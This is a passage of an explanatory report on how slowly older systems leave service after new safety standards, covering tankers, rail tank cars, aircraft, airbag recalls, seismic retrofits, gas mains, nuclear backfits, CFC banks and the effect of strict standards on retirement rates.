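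The phase-out explains only part of this, because many tankers dated from a shipbuilding boom in the mid-1970s and were due for retirement around 2000 anyway. As a rough comparison, if every tanker lasted 25 years and the fleet started with an even spread of ages, replacement alone, starting in July 1993, would have brought double hulls to half of the fleet in early 2006 and to 95% in 2017. The fleet actually reached those levels about three and six years earlier, respectively, partly because of the boom.

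Ranheim expected the fleet to grow by 61% between 2003 and 2010, while the single-hull share fell from 49% to 4%. If the fleet starts at 100 units of capacity, single-hull capacity falls from 49 units to about 6. That is a fall of 87%, compared with 92% for the share, so most of the change came from ships leaving the oil trade rather than from fleet growth. Owners converted some of these ships into dry cargo carriers instead of scrapping them.

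### What double hulls prevented, and at what cost

The best evidence on harm comes from individual accidents. Regressions on accidents that the US Coast Guard investigated between 2001 and 2008 suggest that a double hull reduced spill size on average by 62% for tanker ships but only 20% for tank barges. The regressions account for the many accidents that spilled nothing. They estimate spill size only after an accident has occurred, so they don't show whether double-hull vessels have fewer accidents.

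Putting the 62% figure into the formula for total risk gives a rough estimate for the whole fleet. If single- and double-hull tankers had accidents equally often per ton of capacity, double hulls would have cut the oil spilled in tanker accidents by about 32% at the end of 2002 and 52% at the end of 2008. The estimate also assumes that accidents elsewhere resemble those in the Coast Guard's records.

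National spill totals would be a misleading measure of the effect of double hulls, because spillage in American waters fell between 1991 and 1995, when most tankers still had single hulls. The National Academies attribute that fall to several changes, notably greater awareness among owners and operators. They also warn that some double-hull ships have no lengthwise division through their cargo tanks and therefore don't give extra protection in every kind of accident.

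Shipowners paid for double hulls first, but oil buyers would eventually pay if freight rates rose enough to cover the cost. The National Research Council estimated that a double hull added 9 to 17% to the cost of building a tanker and 5 to 13% to the cost of running it. For a fleet of the size and mix in use in 1996, that came to about $1.5 billion a year, or 10 cents per barrel of oil. Other estimates for oil shipped to the United States were 14 and 16 cents per barrel.

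In the mid-1990s, tanker rates averaged around 60% of what an owner needed to cover running costs and earn a 10% return on a new ship. Old single-hull tankers cost their owners much less and could still make money. Owners knew the phase-out was coming, but the deadline was distant, so they had little reason to replace a profitable ship early. In 1996, orders for new tankers were at their lowest in more than eight years.

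IMO had spread the phase-out over many years because shipyards couldn't convert every tanker at once without severely disrupting trade. But the European and Japanese forecasts that the Council reviewed both predicted spare shipbuilding capacity, even at peak demand. The yards did deliver the ships, and Ranheim puts investment in new tankers at $327 billion between 2000 and 2008. Most of that money would have been spent anyway, to replace worn-out ships or carry more oil. If double hulls added 9 to 17% to the price of a tanker, they account for $27 billion to $48 billion of the total.

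### DOT-111 rail tank cars

The DOT-111 has long been the standard American tank car for liquids that don't need a pressurised tank. Its shell is 7/16 of an inch thick, and regulations don't require shields at its ends, where a neighbouring car can puncture it in a derailment. DOT-111 cars have released burning cargo in several derailments. The worst rail disaster of recent decades involving leaking tank cars killed 47 people in the Canadian town of Lac-Mégantic in 2013 (WTOP News, *NTSB says fiery 2024 North Dakota derailment proves the need to replace*, 2026).

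In May 2015, the US Department of Transportation set a new standard for rail tank cars, the DOT-117. A new car of this type has a shell 9/16 of an inch thick, protection against heat, full-height shields at both ends and better-protected valves. That December, Congress revised the timetable in the Fixing America's Surface Transportation (FAST) Act, which set deadlines by cargo. Older DOT-111 cars had to stop carrying crude oil in 2018 and ethanol in 2023. For other flammable liquids, the deadline was May 2025 for the most dangerous group and is May 2029 for the rest.

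Tank cars ordered from October 2011 to carry crude oil or ethanol had to meet an industry standard called CPC-1232, which was stricter than DOT-111 but weaker than DOT-117. The 2015 rule made these cars legacy systems less than four years later, but it gave them later deadlines for crude oil than DOT-111 cars, up to May 2025 for those with an outer jacket.

The latest annual count, in the Bureau of Transportation Statistics' *Progress Toward Safer Rail Tank Cars Transporting Flammable Liquids* (2025), covers 101,116 cars that carried flammable liquids in 2024.

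| Type of car | Number in 2024 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| New DOT-117 | 40,369 | 39.9% |
| Older car retrofitted to DOT-117R | 33,388 | 33.0% |
| Other types, mostly pressurised cars that exceed the standard | 7,651 | 7.6% |
| DOT-111 | 11,779 | 11.6% |
| CPC-1232 | 7,929 | 7.8% |

The usually cited figure of 73% includes both new and retrofitted DOT-117 cars. Adding the other car types that exceed the standard raises the share to about 80%.

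An owner can comply by scrapping a DOT-111 car, retrofitting it or using it for something other than flammable liquids. The number of DOT-111 cars carrying flammable liquids fell by 22.5% between 2023 and 2024, but the Bureau's count doesn't separate these outcomes. Cars that have moved to another cargo don't appear in the table, and some of them may still carry dangerous materials. WTOP News notes that the law will let DOT-111 cars carry other hazardous materials even after 2029.

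The next table compares the spread of DOT-117 cars and double hulls. The tanker figures come from Ranheim and UNCTAD. The tank car figures come from the Bureau, except the 2016 figure, which comes from the trade magazine Progressive Railroading.

| Time since the rule for new systems | Double hulls, share of tanker capacity | New and retrofitted DOT-117s, share of tank cars carrying flammable liquids |
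|---|---|---|
| 1 to 2 years | No figure | 8% (2016) |
| 4 to 5 years | 22% (1997) | 48% (2019) |
| 9 to 10 years | 51% (end of 2002) | 73% (2024) |
| 15 to 16 years | 84% (end of 2008) | Not yet reached |
| 17 to 18 years | About 95% (early 2011) | Not yet reached |

Retrofits are the main reason for the difference. Without the 33,388 retrofitted cars, DOT-117 cars would have made up only 40% of the present fleet in 2024. Replacing cars only at the end of their service life would have been slower still, because a railway car can stay in service for up to 50 years. If all tank cars lasted that long and their ages were evenly spread, fewer than a fifth would meet a new standard after nine and a half years.

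Falling demand also helped owners meet the crude oil deadlines with fewer new cars. The number of cars carrying crude oil dropped from 30,929 in 2019 to 10,410 in 2024, partly because pipelines offer an alternative. The order of the deadlines also mattered for risk. In 2020, more than 80% of crude oil cars already complied, compared with 54% of the whole fleet, according to the Bureau of Transportation Statistics' *More Rail Tank Cars Meet DOT-117 Safety Standards in 2020* (2021).

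### How safe are the retrofitted cars?

A retrofitted car can keep its old 7/16-inch shell. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American transport accidents, concludes in *North Dakota Derailment and Hazardous Materials Release Prompts Renewed Call to Accelerate* (2026) that retrofitted cars have not brought the same safety improvements as newly built ones, but it doesn't quantify the difference. If a retrofit achieved half the benefit of a new car, the fleet in the table would have about 56% of the possible risk reduction from DOT-117 cars, compared with 73% if the two were equally safe.

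The NTSB reached this conclusion after a freight train derailed near Bordulac, North Dakota, in July 2024. Methanol leaked from breached tank cars and caught fire. The heat then tore open three cars carrying anhydrous ammonia, which is poisonous to inhale. No one was injured in the derailment, and few people lived nearby.

A weak car can start a fire that destroys a stronger one beside it, so the danger from a legacy car also depends on its place in the train. Adding up the risk of each car separately leaves this out. The NTSB recommended research into how far apart railways should keep flammable and poisonous cargoes. Keeping them farther apart could reduce the risk from old cars before anyone replaces them.

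These accident and fleet records contain no estimate for the whole DOT-117 programme comparable to the one for double hulls. Serious derailments are rare, and shipments of crude oil by rail have changed too much for a simple comparison of yearly accidents. Tank car owners, mostly leasing companies and the firms that ship the liquids, pay the initial cost and can try to recover it through rents and prices.

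Workshops should be able to meet the 2029 deadline. The Bureau says owners must replace 17,585 cars over five years, or about 3,500 a year. The workshops that answered its survey planned to build or retrofit 4,436 in 2025. The 17,585 figure leaves out 2,123 older cars that carried more than one flammable liquid during the year. Including them raises the requirement to about 3,900 a year, still below the planned output.

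Meeting an earlier deadline would be harder. *US Senators revive rail safety bill after toxic derailment*, a news report from February 2026, describes a bill that would move the end of the DOT-111 phase-out to 2027. Owners could meet that date partly by switching old cars to other cargo, which would improve compliance figures more than safety.

### Aircraft

Airlines replace aircraft slowly. The average age of the world's airliners reached 14.8 years in 2024, according to the International Air Transport Association, the airlines' trade body. Airlines typically retire 2 or 3% of the fleet each year, usually when an aircraft is around 25 years old. Late deliveries from Boeing and Airbus have recently made them keep old aircraft longer.

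Aviation regulators can require repairs to aircraft already in service instead of waiting for them to be retired. When the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) finds an unsafe condition that other aircraft of the same design are likely to share, it can issue an airworthiness directive. The directive specifies the affected models, the inspection or repair they need and the time allowed, which may be a date or a number of flights or flying hours. After that deadline, nobody may legally fly an affected aircraft until the work is done. In January 2024, a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines Boeing 737-9 in flight. The next day, the FAA grounded about 171 aircraft of that type until airlines had inspected them.

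The FAA can also require a retrofit through its operating rules for airlines. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, it issued a rule in January 2002 requiring airlines to fit reinforced cockpit doors by 9 April 2003 on their airliners, including those already in service. Foreign airlines flying to the United States had to meet the same deadline. Compliance therefore rose from almost none of the fleet to essentially all of it in about 15 months.

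A second barrier protects the cockpit when a pilot opens the door during a flight. In 2023 the FAA required these barriers, but only on newly built aircraft, and it later postponed the start date from August 2025 to mid-2026. If airliners last 25 years and the fleet stays the same size, the share with a barrier will reach 95% in about 2050. By contrast, airlines had only months to fit existing aircraft with reinforced cockpit doors, which address the same threat.

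The doors' effect on harm is hard to measure because hijackings are rare. No hijacker has taken over an American passenger flight since 2001, but airport screening also became stricter, and passengers became more willing to resist. The doors also created a danger. In 2015, a Germanwings co-pilot locked his captain out of the cockpit and crashed the aircraft, killing all 150 people on board. Airlines bought the doors, and in 2003 Congress provided $100 million to reimburse American carriers for part of the cost.

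### Vehicle recalls and the Takata airbag

A recall can reach vehicles built years ago, but American law puts the duty on the manufacturer, which must notify owners of a safety defect and repair it for free, generally on vehicles up to 15 years old. Federal law sets no deadline for private owners to accept the repair, and used-car dealers may sell vehicles without it.

Recalled vehicles are less likely to be repaired the older they are. In 2016, J.D. Power, a market research firm, reported that 73% of recalled vehicles from model years 2013 to 2017 had been repaired, compared with 44% of those from 2003 to 2007. Manufacturers lose track of cars as they are resold, and owners of older cars use dealers' workshops less. Unless the manufacturer can send a software update, the owner also has to do without the car for part of a day.

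The Takata recall is the largest in American history, covering about 67 million airbag inflators, which fill the airbag by burning a chemical propellant. Years of heat and humidity can damage Takata's propellant so that it burns too fast and bursts the metal case, throwing fragments at the driver or passenger. At least 28 people have died this way in the United States. The danger grows with age, and the cars whose owners are hardest to reach are often the oldest and therefore the most dangerous.

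One group of Honda and Acura cars from model years 2001 to 2003 shows how much risk can remain after most recalled cars have been repaired. Honda recalled the group between 2008 and 2011 because of faulty airbag inflators. By June 2016 it had repaired more than 70% of the cars, but about 313,000 were still unrepaired. That month, NHTSA reported that up to half of these inflators had ruptured in tests, and it told owners of unrepaired cars not to drive them except to a dealer for repair.

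A repair removes the dangerous inflator, but some early replacements used the same kind of propellant and had to be replaced again later. Parts were also scarce, so NHTSA prioritized repairs by the age of the car and the local climate. Owners had to spend time getting the repair but did not pay for it. Manufacturers paid, and in 2017, before filing for bankruptcy, Takata agreed to provide $850 million towards their losses.

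### Why were some programmes faster?

The speed of a phase-out or retrofit depends partly on the number of owners. There were about 3,000 oil tankers at the end of 1995, according to the National Research Council, compared with hundreds of millions of light vehicles in the United States. A regulator can write to every tanker owner and expect a reply. But tanker owners still didn't order double hulls early, because they kept old ships while they were profitable.

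Regulators can use registration to see which systems are still in use. Every North American tank car has its own identification number, and its owner must record its construction and cargo. The Bureau could therefore find the 18 older jacketed CPC-1232 cars still carrying ethanol in 2024, a year before their deadline. Aircraft maintenance records serve a similar purpose. Car registers also identify vehicles, but recall notices won't reach owners whose registered addresses are several years out of date.

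Inspection can delay retirement as well as speed it up. An airline inspector who finds an overdue repair can ground an aircraft. Under IMO's inspection scheme for tankers, single-hull ships that passed could keep trading after 2010. The scheme's value depended on whether a well-maintained single-hull ship was an acceptable risk, because passing an inspection did not add a second hull.

The capacity of workshops and factories limits how soon a deadline can take effect. Shipyards and tank car shops had enough capacity for the extra work, but a shortage of replacement inflators slowed Takata airbag repairs in the early years. That shortage doesn't explain why some cars remained unrepaired long after supplies improved.

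Australia's Takata recall provides the best evidence for controlling access. The government made the recall compulsory in 2018, with a deadline at the end of 2020. State authorities could refuse or cancel the registration of cars with the most dangerous airbags, so owners who ignored the free repair risked losing the right to drive their cars. By the deadline, manufacturers had repaired or otherwise accounted for more than 99% of the affected vehicles, including those scrapped or no longer registered. Millions of cars in the United States still had unrepaired Takata inflators then. Australia had far fewer vehicles to repair and also ran a large publicity campaign, so its registration rules probably don't explain the whole difference.

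Ports have the same power over tankers, and railways have it over tank cars, but only for the routes and cargoes that the rules cover. Single-hull tankers could therefore keep working between Indonesian ports after 2010, and a DOT-111 tank car that is no longer allowed to carry ethanol can still carry some other hazardous cargoes.

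## How slowly does risk fall in buildings, pipelines and other infrastructure?

In a typical year, England demolishes fewer than 10,000 of its roughly 25 million homes, or less than 0.04%. Americans scrap their vehicles at more than 100 times that rate. If a safety standard applied only to new homes and nobody upgraded the old ones, about 98% of today's homes would still be standing 50 years later without its protections.

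Other structures also last a long time. The average American highway bridge is more than 40 years old, and the average dam about 60. American nuclear reactors start with a 40-year licence, but the regulator can renew it for 20 years at a time and has allowed several to run for 80. In 2002, Lempert and colleagues reported that about two-thirds of the power plants ever built in the United States were still operating, including half of those built in the first half of the 20th century.

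Many of these plants have outlived their original equipment. According to government estimates in the same study, steam turbines have an average service life of 32 years, and an owner can replace one without closing the plant. A standard for turbines can therefore spread through old plants much faster than a standard for their buildings.

Governments rarely set age limits for structures as they did for single-hull tankers. A new tanker can come from any shipyard, but a new apartment block usually has to go on the site of the old one, so the tenants need somewhere else to live while it is built. Repair is also usually much cheaper than replacement. According to Lempert and colleagues, a major overhaul can make some old plants perform nearly as well as new ones, although the original design of others permanently prevents this. Age is also a poor guide to danger, because buildings of the same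 age may differ greatly in design and upkeep. Regulators therefore tend to look for a particular weakness and order owners to fix it.

### Earthquake retrofits in Los Angeles

In 1981, Los Angeles ordered the owners of about 8,000 old brick buildings to strengthen or demolish them. The walls of these buildings had no steel reinforcement and could fall into the street in an earthquake. Owners had strengthened or demolished most of them by January 1994, when the Northridge earthquake struck. The earthquake damaged some of the strengthened buildings, but they generally did better than unstrengthened ones.

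The 2003 San Simeon earthquake provides similar evidence from Paso Robles, a small Californian city. Two people died there when an unstrengthened brick building partly collapsed, while the few strengthened ones escaped serious damage. There were too few strengthened buildings to estimate the benefit reliably, and they may have been sturdier to begin with.

Northridge also showed the danger of soft-storey buildings, in which the ground floor is much weaker than the floors above, often because it is mostly open parking space. Sixteen people died when the ground floor of one such apartment block collapsed. Los Angeles didn't require owners to strengthen these buildings until 2015, 21 years later. According to *Soft Story Retrofit Program*, from the city's Department of Building and Safety (LADBS), the law covers wooden buildings of two or more storeys that predate the 1978 building code and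 have parking or a similar open space on the ground floor. It exempts residential buildings with three or fewer units.

Owners had two years from the city's order to submit plans, three and a half to get a permit and seven to finish the work. Fraijo and Emmen (2016) note in *City of Los Angeles Releases List of 13500 Soft First Story Buildings* that owners could also demolish the building. By March 2019, work was finished on 14% of the buildings that needed it, according to KFI AM 640's *14% of Soft-Story Structures Compliant With 2015 L.A. Seismic Retrofit Law* (2019). Connect CRE's *City of L.A. Charts Milestone on Road to Seismic Retrofits* reports a rise from 5% to about 27% in 14 months around that time.

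LADBS's *Soft Story Retrofit Program Status* (2024) counts 12,347 buildings in the programme on 1 February 2024. Owners had submitted plans for 95% of them and completed the work on 9,377, or 76%. Some of the other 2,970 had not yet reached their deadlines, because the city had issued its orders in stages.

These figures may be wrong. The Los Angeles Times' *Los Angeles’ building earthquake retrofit data have been outdated for years* (2024) found that the city's retrofit records were inaccurate. For example, they listed City Hall as unstrengthened, although workers had finished strengthening it in 2001. The city stopped publishing monthly progress reports in February 2024, after the newspaper began asking questions.

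Owners pay most of the cost. They can recover up to half of it from tenants, but no more than $38 a month for ten years, according to ABC7's *Apartment collapse threat*. The maximum is therefore $4,560 per apartment. Weinstein Construction's *Greater Los Angeles Soft Story retrofitting History*, a contractor's page, cites an estimate by the engineer Keith Porter that owners spent $1.3 billion on 8,100 buildings with 117,000 housing units. That is about $11,000 per unit, so under the cap the average owner could recover less than half.

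Los Angeles has not had an earthquake as destructive as Northridge since these retrofits began, so estimates of how many lives the retrofits will save depend on engineering models and on how similar buildings have held up in earthquakes elsewhere.

The same 2015 law gives owners 25 years to comply for older concrete buildings that lack enough steel reinforcement to bend without breaking. LADBS's *Non-Ductile Concrete Retrofit Program Status* (February 2024) counted 1,194 of these buildings. Owners had submitted plans for 12% and completed work on 6%. A large concrete building costs more to strengthen than a small apartment block, but it may also hold many more people.

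The longer deadline matters because one earthquake can cause most of the harm that a retrofit programme is meant to prevent. Suppose the chance of a destructive earthquake is 2% a year and owners retrofit their buildings at a steady pace until the deadline. A typical building then has about a 7% chance of going through such an earthquake before its retrofit if the deadline is seven years, and about a 21% chance if it is 25 years.

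### Cast-iron gas mains

Gas mains are the pipes, usually under streets, that feed the smaller lines to each building. Many of the oldest in the United States are cast iron. The biggest threat to them is earth movement, according to the *Cast and Wrought Iron Inventory* from PHMSA, the federal pipeline regulator. Ground that shifts because of frost, nearby digging or a change in groundwater can crack the pipe. Graphitization also gradually turns the iron into a softer material, which makes cracks more likely.

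A change in the gas also made the joints leak. Gas companies originally supplied manufactured gas, which was wet and kept the packing in the joints moist. When they switched to dry natural gas in the mid-20th century, the packing dried out and shrank, which made the pipes more hazardous even though nobody had altered them.

The American Gas Association's *Growth in Natural Gas Mains by Material* (2025) uses federal data to give the mileage of each pipe material for every year since 1990. Steel without corrosion protection is the other major target for replacement.

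| Year | Cast-iron mains (miles) | Cast iron as a share of all mains | Unprotected steel mains (miles) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1990 | 59,556 | 6.8% | 108,941 |
| 2000 | 46,007 | 4.4% | 82,855 |
| 2010 | 35,246 | 2.9% | 65,844 |
| 2020 | 20,447 | 1.5% | 45,031 |
| 2023 | 16,337 | 1.2% | 39,320 |

Cast-iron mileage took about 24 years to halve. Over the whole period it fell by 73%. Its share of total mileage fell further, by 82%, because companies were also laying hundreds of thousands of miles of new plastic pipe. The association's summary gives a combined fall of 83% for cast iron and unprotected steel, but the figures in its table give 67%. The association warns that its data may contain errors, and the reported mileage of cast iron rises in some years.

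Gas companies remove a fairly constant number of miles of cast-iron main each year, which eliminates the last of it sooner than removing a constant percentage would. They removed about 1,400 miles a year between 2018 and 2023, and at that pace the last would be gone in about 2035. If they removed 5.7% of the remaining miles each year, the average rate since 2010, a twentieth of the 1990 mileage would still be in use in about 2052.

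Some states will take longer than others to remove their iron gas pipes. According to PHMSA, 24 states have none left. Figures in Pipeline & Gas Journal imply that New Jersey, New York, Massachusetts, Pennsylvania and Michigan had more than half of the remaining iron mains in 2020. *Pipeline Safety Data Presentation* (2025), from Pennsylvania's utility regulator, the PUC, shows that the state removed a fifth of its iron mains between 2020 and 2024. If it kept removing the same number of miles each year, it would finish in about 2040.

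Iron gas mains cause far more harm per mile than other gas mains. Between 2005 and 2025, they averaged about 2.2% of main mileage but accounted for 8% of the reported incidents on gas mains and 33% of the deaths. Per mile, an iron main was nearly four times as likely as another main to have an incident and caused about 20 times as many deaths. PHMSA compares the 8% with iron's present share of mains, about 1%, which makes iron look at least eight times as dangerous as its mileage would suggest. That overstates the difference because iron's share was higher in earlier years.

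If the death rates per mile haven't changed, the last 1.2% of mains still cause about a fifth of all deaths from gas mains. This estimate is uncertain because fatal accidents are rare. The recent accidents that PHMSA lists killed 12 people between 2011 and 2019, five of them in one explosion in Allentown, Pennsylvania.

It is unclear whether companies removed the most dangerous pipes first. An iron main in Allentown caused a fatal explosion in 1990. The next year, the NTSB recommended that the government make companies find and replace dangerous iron pipes. In response, the pipeline regulator issued two notices reminding companies of existing rules and encouraging them to look for pipes that needed replacing. The Allentown main that exploded in 2011 dated from 1928 and was still in use two decades after the recommendation.

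Since August 2011, companies have had to run programmes to assess and reduce the risks in their networks. If they have been removing the worst pipes first, accidents per remaining mile of iron should have fallen. PHMSA's totals combine 2005 to 2025, so they can't show whether this happened. The mains in its list of recent accidents date from 1903 to 1952, which suggests that removing pipes strictly by age would miss some dangerous ones.

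### When must an old nuclear plant meet a new requirement?

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) calls a change that it requires at an existing plant a backfit. Under the backfit rule in the Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR), the NRC can generally require a backfit only if it would substantially increase the protection of public health or security and that increase would justify the cost.

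The NRC introduced the cost condition in 1985. A federal court then ruled that the agency could not consider cost when deciding what "adequate protection" of the public requires, according to the Environmental Law Reporter's *Union of Concerned Scientists v. NRC*. Existing plants must make any change necessary for adequate protection, whatever it costs, and the cost condition applies only to improvements beyond that.

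The NRC used both grounds after the Fukushima disaster of 2011. Operators there had struggled to open the vents that release pressure from the containment, the sealed structure around a reactor. In 2012, the NRC ordered American plants of similar design to have reliable vents, which it considered necessary for adequate protection. In 2013, it ordered that the vents also work in a severe accident, when the reactor core has already been damaged. According to an NRC table of its orders, it justified the 2013 order as a substantial improvement worth the cost.

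A cost test makes it harder to require changes at plants that will soon close. Ignoring interest, a $10 million upgrade that prevents $500,000 of expected harm a year is worth making if the plant will run for another 40 years, but not if it will close in 10. Renewing a plant's licence can therefore justify an upgrade that was previously too expensive.

NRC staff wanted to put the lessons of Fukushima into a permanent rule. In 2019, the commissioners voted three to two to remove large parts of the proposal, according to *Commissioners Disagree on Final Rulemaking in Response to Fukushima Accident* (2019) by the law firm Morgan Lewis. They dropped requirements for training, drills and a new analysis of earthquake and flood hazards. The majority found no basis for concluding that writing these into the rule would substantially increase protection.

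Plants had carried out most of the earlier orders by then, so the final rule added little. The NRC put the rule's total cost at $7.2 million, or about $110,000 per site according to Power Magazine. The NRC had ordered 33 plants to study their earthquake risk in more detail because new estimates of the hazard exceeded what they had been designed for, but the final rule didn't require them to make changes in response. Exchange Monitor's *Divided NRC Approves Post Fukushima Nuclear Safety Rule* reports that Senator Edward Markey accused the commission of ignoring the lessons of Fukushima.

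The backfit rule protects owners from having to rebuild a plant every time engineers find a safer design. It also lets a plant legally run for decades without meeting every requirement for new plants, as long as the NRC considers it adequately safe.

### Chlorofluorocarbons in old equipment

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are gases that manufacturers once used in refrigerators, air conditioners, spray cans and insulating foam. They destroy the ozone layer, which shields the Earth from ultraviolet light. Countries agreed under the 1987 Montreal Protocol to end nearly all production of the main CFCs by 2010. But the treaty doesn't prohibit leaks from equipment that already contains them.

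Lickley, Solomon and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying contributions of chlorofluorocarbon banks to emissions*, estimated how much remained in these stocks, which researchers call banks. Once production stops, a bank shrinks only as the gas leaks out or someone recovers and destroys it:

Bank next year = bank this year × (1 − share that leaks in a year)

*Bayesian assessment of chlorofluorocarbon (CFC), hydrochlorofluorocarbon (HCFC) and halon banks* (Lickley, Daniel and colleagues, 2022) gives typical leak rates. Spray cans and similar products release all their gas within two years. Much cooling equipment loses 10 to 20% a year, so half its gas is gone in three to seven years. Some foam loses as little as 2% a year and would take 34 years to release half. Slow leaks mostly postpone the harm and leave more time to recover the gas, unlike the slow retirement of cars, which increases the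 total harm.

The 2020 study projected that if nobody recovers the banks, ozone-destroying chlorine over Antarctica will return to its 1980 level in 2080. Destroying all the banks in 2020 would have brought that date forward to 2074, and destroying them in 2000 would have brought it forward to 2067. Waiting from 2000 to 2020 lost seven of the possible 13 years. Lickley and colleagues acknowledge that nobody could destroy every bank, but some recovery is possible. For example, burying old foam carefully in landfill instead of shredding it lets soil break down some of the gas.

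In *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*, the World Meteorological Organization expects the Antarctic ozone layer to recover by about 2066. That date and 2080 come from different assessments, so the gap between them doesn't measure the effect of the banks.

CFCs also stay in the air for decades after they leak, so gas already released from old refrigerators would keep destroying ozone even if all those refrigerators disappeared tomorrow. *Joint inference of CFC lifetimes and banks suggests previously unidentified emissions* (Lickley, Fletcher and colleagues, 2021) estimates the average lifetime at about 49 years for CFC-11, common in foam, and 85 years for CFC-12, common in cooling equipment.

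Nobody can measure the banks directly. One method subtracts estimated emissions from reported production, but small errors in those large totals can greatly change the result. The 2020 study found that if the true production of CFC-11 was 5% higher than reported, the estimated bank in 2011 would be about 50% larger. The 2022 study used a more elaborate method and concluded that production was probably higher than reported and that banks were probably larger than in earlier international assessments. These conclusions depend on that study's assumptions about how long the gases last in the air.

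Uncertainty about the banks also makes illegal production harder to detect, because a rise in emissions could come from old equipment or a new factory. The 2021 study estimated that banks released about 54,000 tonnes of CFC-11 a year between 2014 and 2016, around 70% of total emissions. It attributed another 23,000 tonnes a year to unexpected sources, with a plausible range of 14,000 to 36,000. Its estimate for unexpected CFC-12 emissions was 18,000 tonnes a year, but the range included zero.

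The production ban also exempts CFCs that factories use to make other chemicals, on the assumption that only about 0.5% would escape. Reimann, Western and colleagues (2026) find in *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer* that emissions from this kind of industrial use are slowing the recovery too. Destroying the banks would not stop those emissions, because factories are still producing the gas.

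## Can strict rules for new systems keep old ones in use longer?

If a safety standard makes new systems more expensive, some owners repair their old ones instead of replacing them, so old systems stay in use longer than past retirement rates would suggest. This delay can make total harm higher for some years than it would have been without the standard.

*The Effects of Vintage-Differentiated Environmental Regulation* (Stavins, 2005) uses the term "vintage-differentiated regulation" for rules whose strictness depends on when a system entered use. The most common form is grandfathering, which exempts systems that existed before a rule from all or part of it. American law does this for cars, factories, power plants and buildings. Some AI laws are also more lenient towards models already released.

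### How a standard delays retirement

Strict standards for new cars can keep old ones on the road longer. Economists call this the Gruenspecht effect, after the economist Howard Gruenspecht, who described it in a 1982 paper on American car emission standards. The owner of a broken car will scrap it if the repair costs more than it adds to the car's value. Suppose the car would sell for $3,000 in working order or $300 as scrap, and the repair costs $2,800. The repair adds only $2,700, so the owner scraps the car. Now suppose a new standard raises the price of new cars. Some buyers choose used ones instead, and the price of this model in working order rises to $3,200. The same repair now adds $2,900, so the owner pays for it and keeps the car in use.

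The argument also applies to machines that nobody resells. In Stavins's model, maintenance costs rise as a machine ages, and a firm retires the machine when those costs equal what the machine earns. If a standard makes new machines more expensive, firms buy fewer of them until the price of their product rises enough to cover the extra cost. The higher product price also keeps old machines profitable for longer. Their owners then have a reason to maintain them better, and the better maintenance extends the machines' lives further.

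Delaying the replacement of old systems slows the fall in harm. It can raise harm above what it would have been without the standard only if new systems were already safer than old ones even without the standard. In that case, each delay forgoes an improvement that would have happened anyway.

### A numerical example

Suppose 1,000 old machines each cause 10 units of harm a year. A new machine causes 5 units under the existing rules, or 4 under a stricter standard. Owners replace 100 old machines a year under the existing rules, but only 80 under the stricter standard because it makes new machines more expensive. The total stays at 1,000 machines, and none of the new ones wears out during the period.

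| Years since the standard | Old machines left, without / with the standard | Annual harm without the standard | Annual harm with the standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 / 1,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 5 | 500 / 600 | 7,500 | 7,600 |
| 10 | 0 / 200 | 5,000 | 5,200 |
| 11 | 0 / 120 | 5,000 | 4,720 |
| 13 | 0 / 0 | 5,000 | 4,000 |

For the first ten years, annual harm is higher with the standard than without it, by up to 4%. After that it is lower, eventually by a fifth, but the reductions don't make up for the earlier increases until the thirteenth year.

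The result depends on how much replacement slows. Each replacement lowers annual harm by five units without the standard and by six with it. If the standard cuts replacements by a sixth, these effects cancel out, because five-sixths of six is five. In general, harm is higher at first if

(1 − s) × (H_old − H_standard) < H_old − H_new

Here s is the share of replacements that the standard prevents, and the three H terms are the hazards of an old system, a new one that meets the standard and a new one built without the standard. If replacements fell by only 10% in this example, the standard would reduce harm from the first year. But the early reduction would be 40% of what a regulator who ignored the delay would expect.

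### Evidence from cars

Gruenspecht studied the American emission standards for 1981 cars. He estimated how sales of new cars and scrappage of old ones respond to prices, and how much the standards added to the cost of a car. Stavins reports that, by these estimates, the standards reduced new-car sales by 2 to 5% over the first five years. Over the first four years, carbon monoxide emissions were about 1% higher than they would have been otherwise, and hydrocarbon emissions were up to 2% higher. Nitrogen oxide emissions fell from the start. After six years, emissions of all three were lower, and by 1990 hydrocarbon emissions were 15% lower. Most of these figures are projections, because Gruenspecht published his paper a year after the standards took effect.

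He later predicted a worse outcome for a Californian rule that would have required manufacturers to sell some electric cars from 1998. He expected them to raise the price of other cars to pay for developing and subsidising the electric ones. He estimated that new-car sales would fall by 2 to 3%, and that pollution from the older cars people kept would more than cancel the benefit. California dropped the 1998 requirement before it took effect, so nobody could check the prediction.

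Jacobsen and van Benthem (2015), in *Vehicle Scrappage and Gasoline Policy*, measured how scrappage responds to the price of used cars. Because other factors, such as repair costs, can affect both, they used changes in the price of gasoline. When gasoline becomes more expensive, fuel-efficient used cars gain value relative to less efficient ones, for reasons that have little to do with repair costs. Using American registrations and prices from 1999 to 2009, they found that a 10% rise in a used car's price lowers its chance of being scrapped by about 7%. For a typical 15-year-old car, that chance would fall from 10.3% a year to about 9.6%.

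If every used vehicle became 10% more expensive and scrappage responded in this way, the current US scrappage rate would fall from 4.5% to about 4.2%. If the rate were the same for vehicles of every age, the number of legacy vehicles would take 16 years to halve instead of 15.

Jacobsen and van Benthem also simulated a tightening of American fuel-economy standards. They estimated that it would save 6.2 billion gallons of gasoline by 2025, compared with 7.1 billion if scrappage didn't change. The Gruenspecht effect therefore reduced the expected savings by about an eighth. The reduction was 14 to 16% for a smaller tightening of one mile per gallon. It ranged from about 7 to 21% when they varied other assumptions, but the standard still saved fuel in every case.

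The simulation scraps every vehicle after age 18, so it leaves out any extra years the oldest ones stay in use. It also measures fuel use rather than injuries. A standard that adds little to the price of a car should affect scrappage less, however much it improves safety.

### Evidence from coal-fired power plants

The effect can be much larger for power plants, which last longer and can be very expensive to bring up to a new standard. In 1977, Congress created New Source Review, a permit programme that sets strict pollution limits for new plants and for old ones that undergo major changes. *Still your grandfather's boiler* (Bialek, Gregory and colleagues, 2022) explains that the programme effectively required large new coal boilers to have scrubbers, which remove sulphur dioxide from exhaust gas. A scrubber for a 100-megawatt boiler cost $25 million to $150 million to install and up to $2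 million a year to run.

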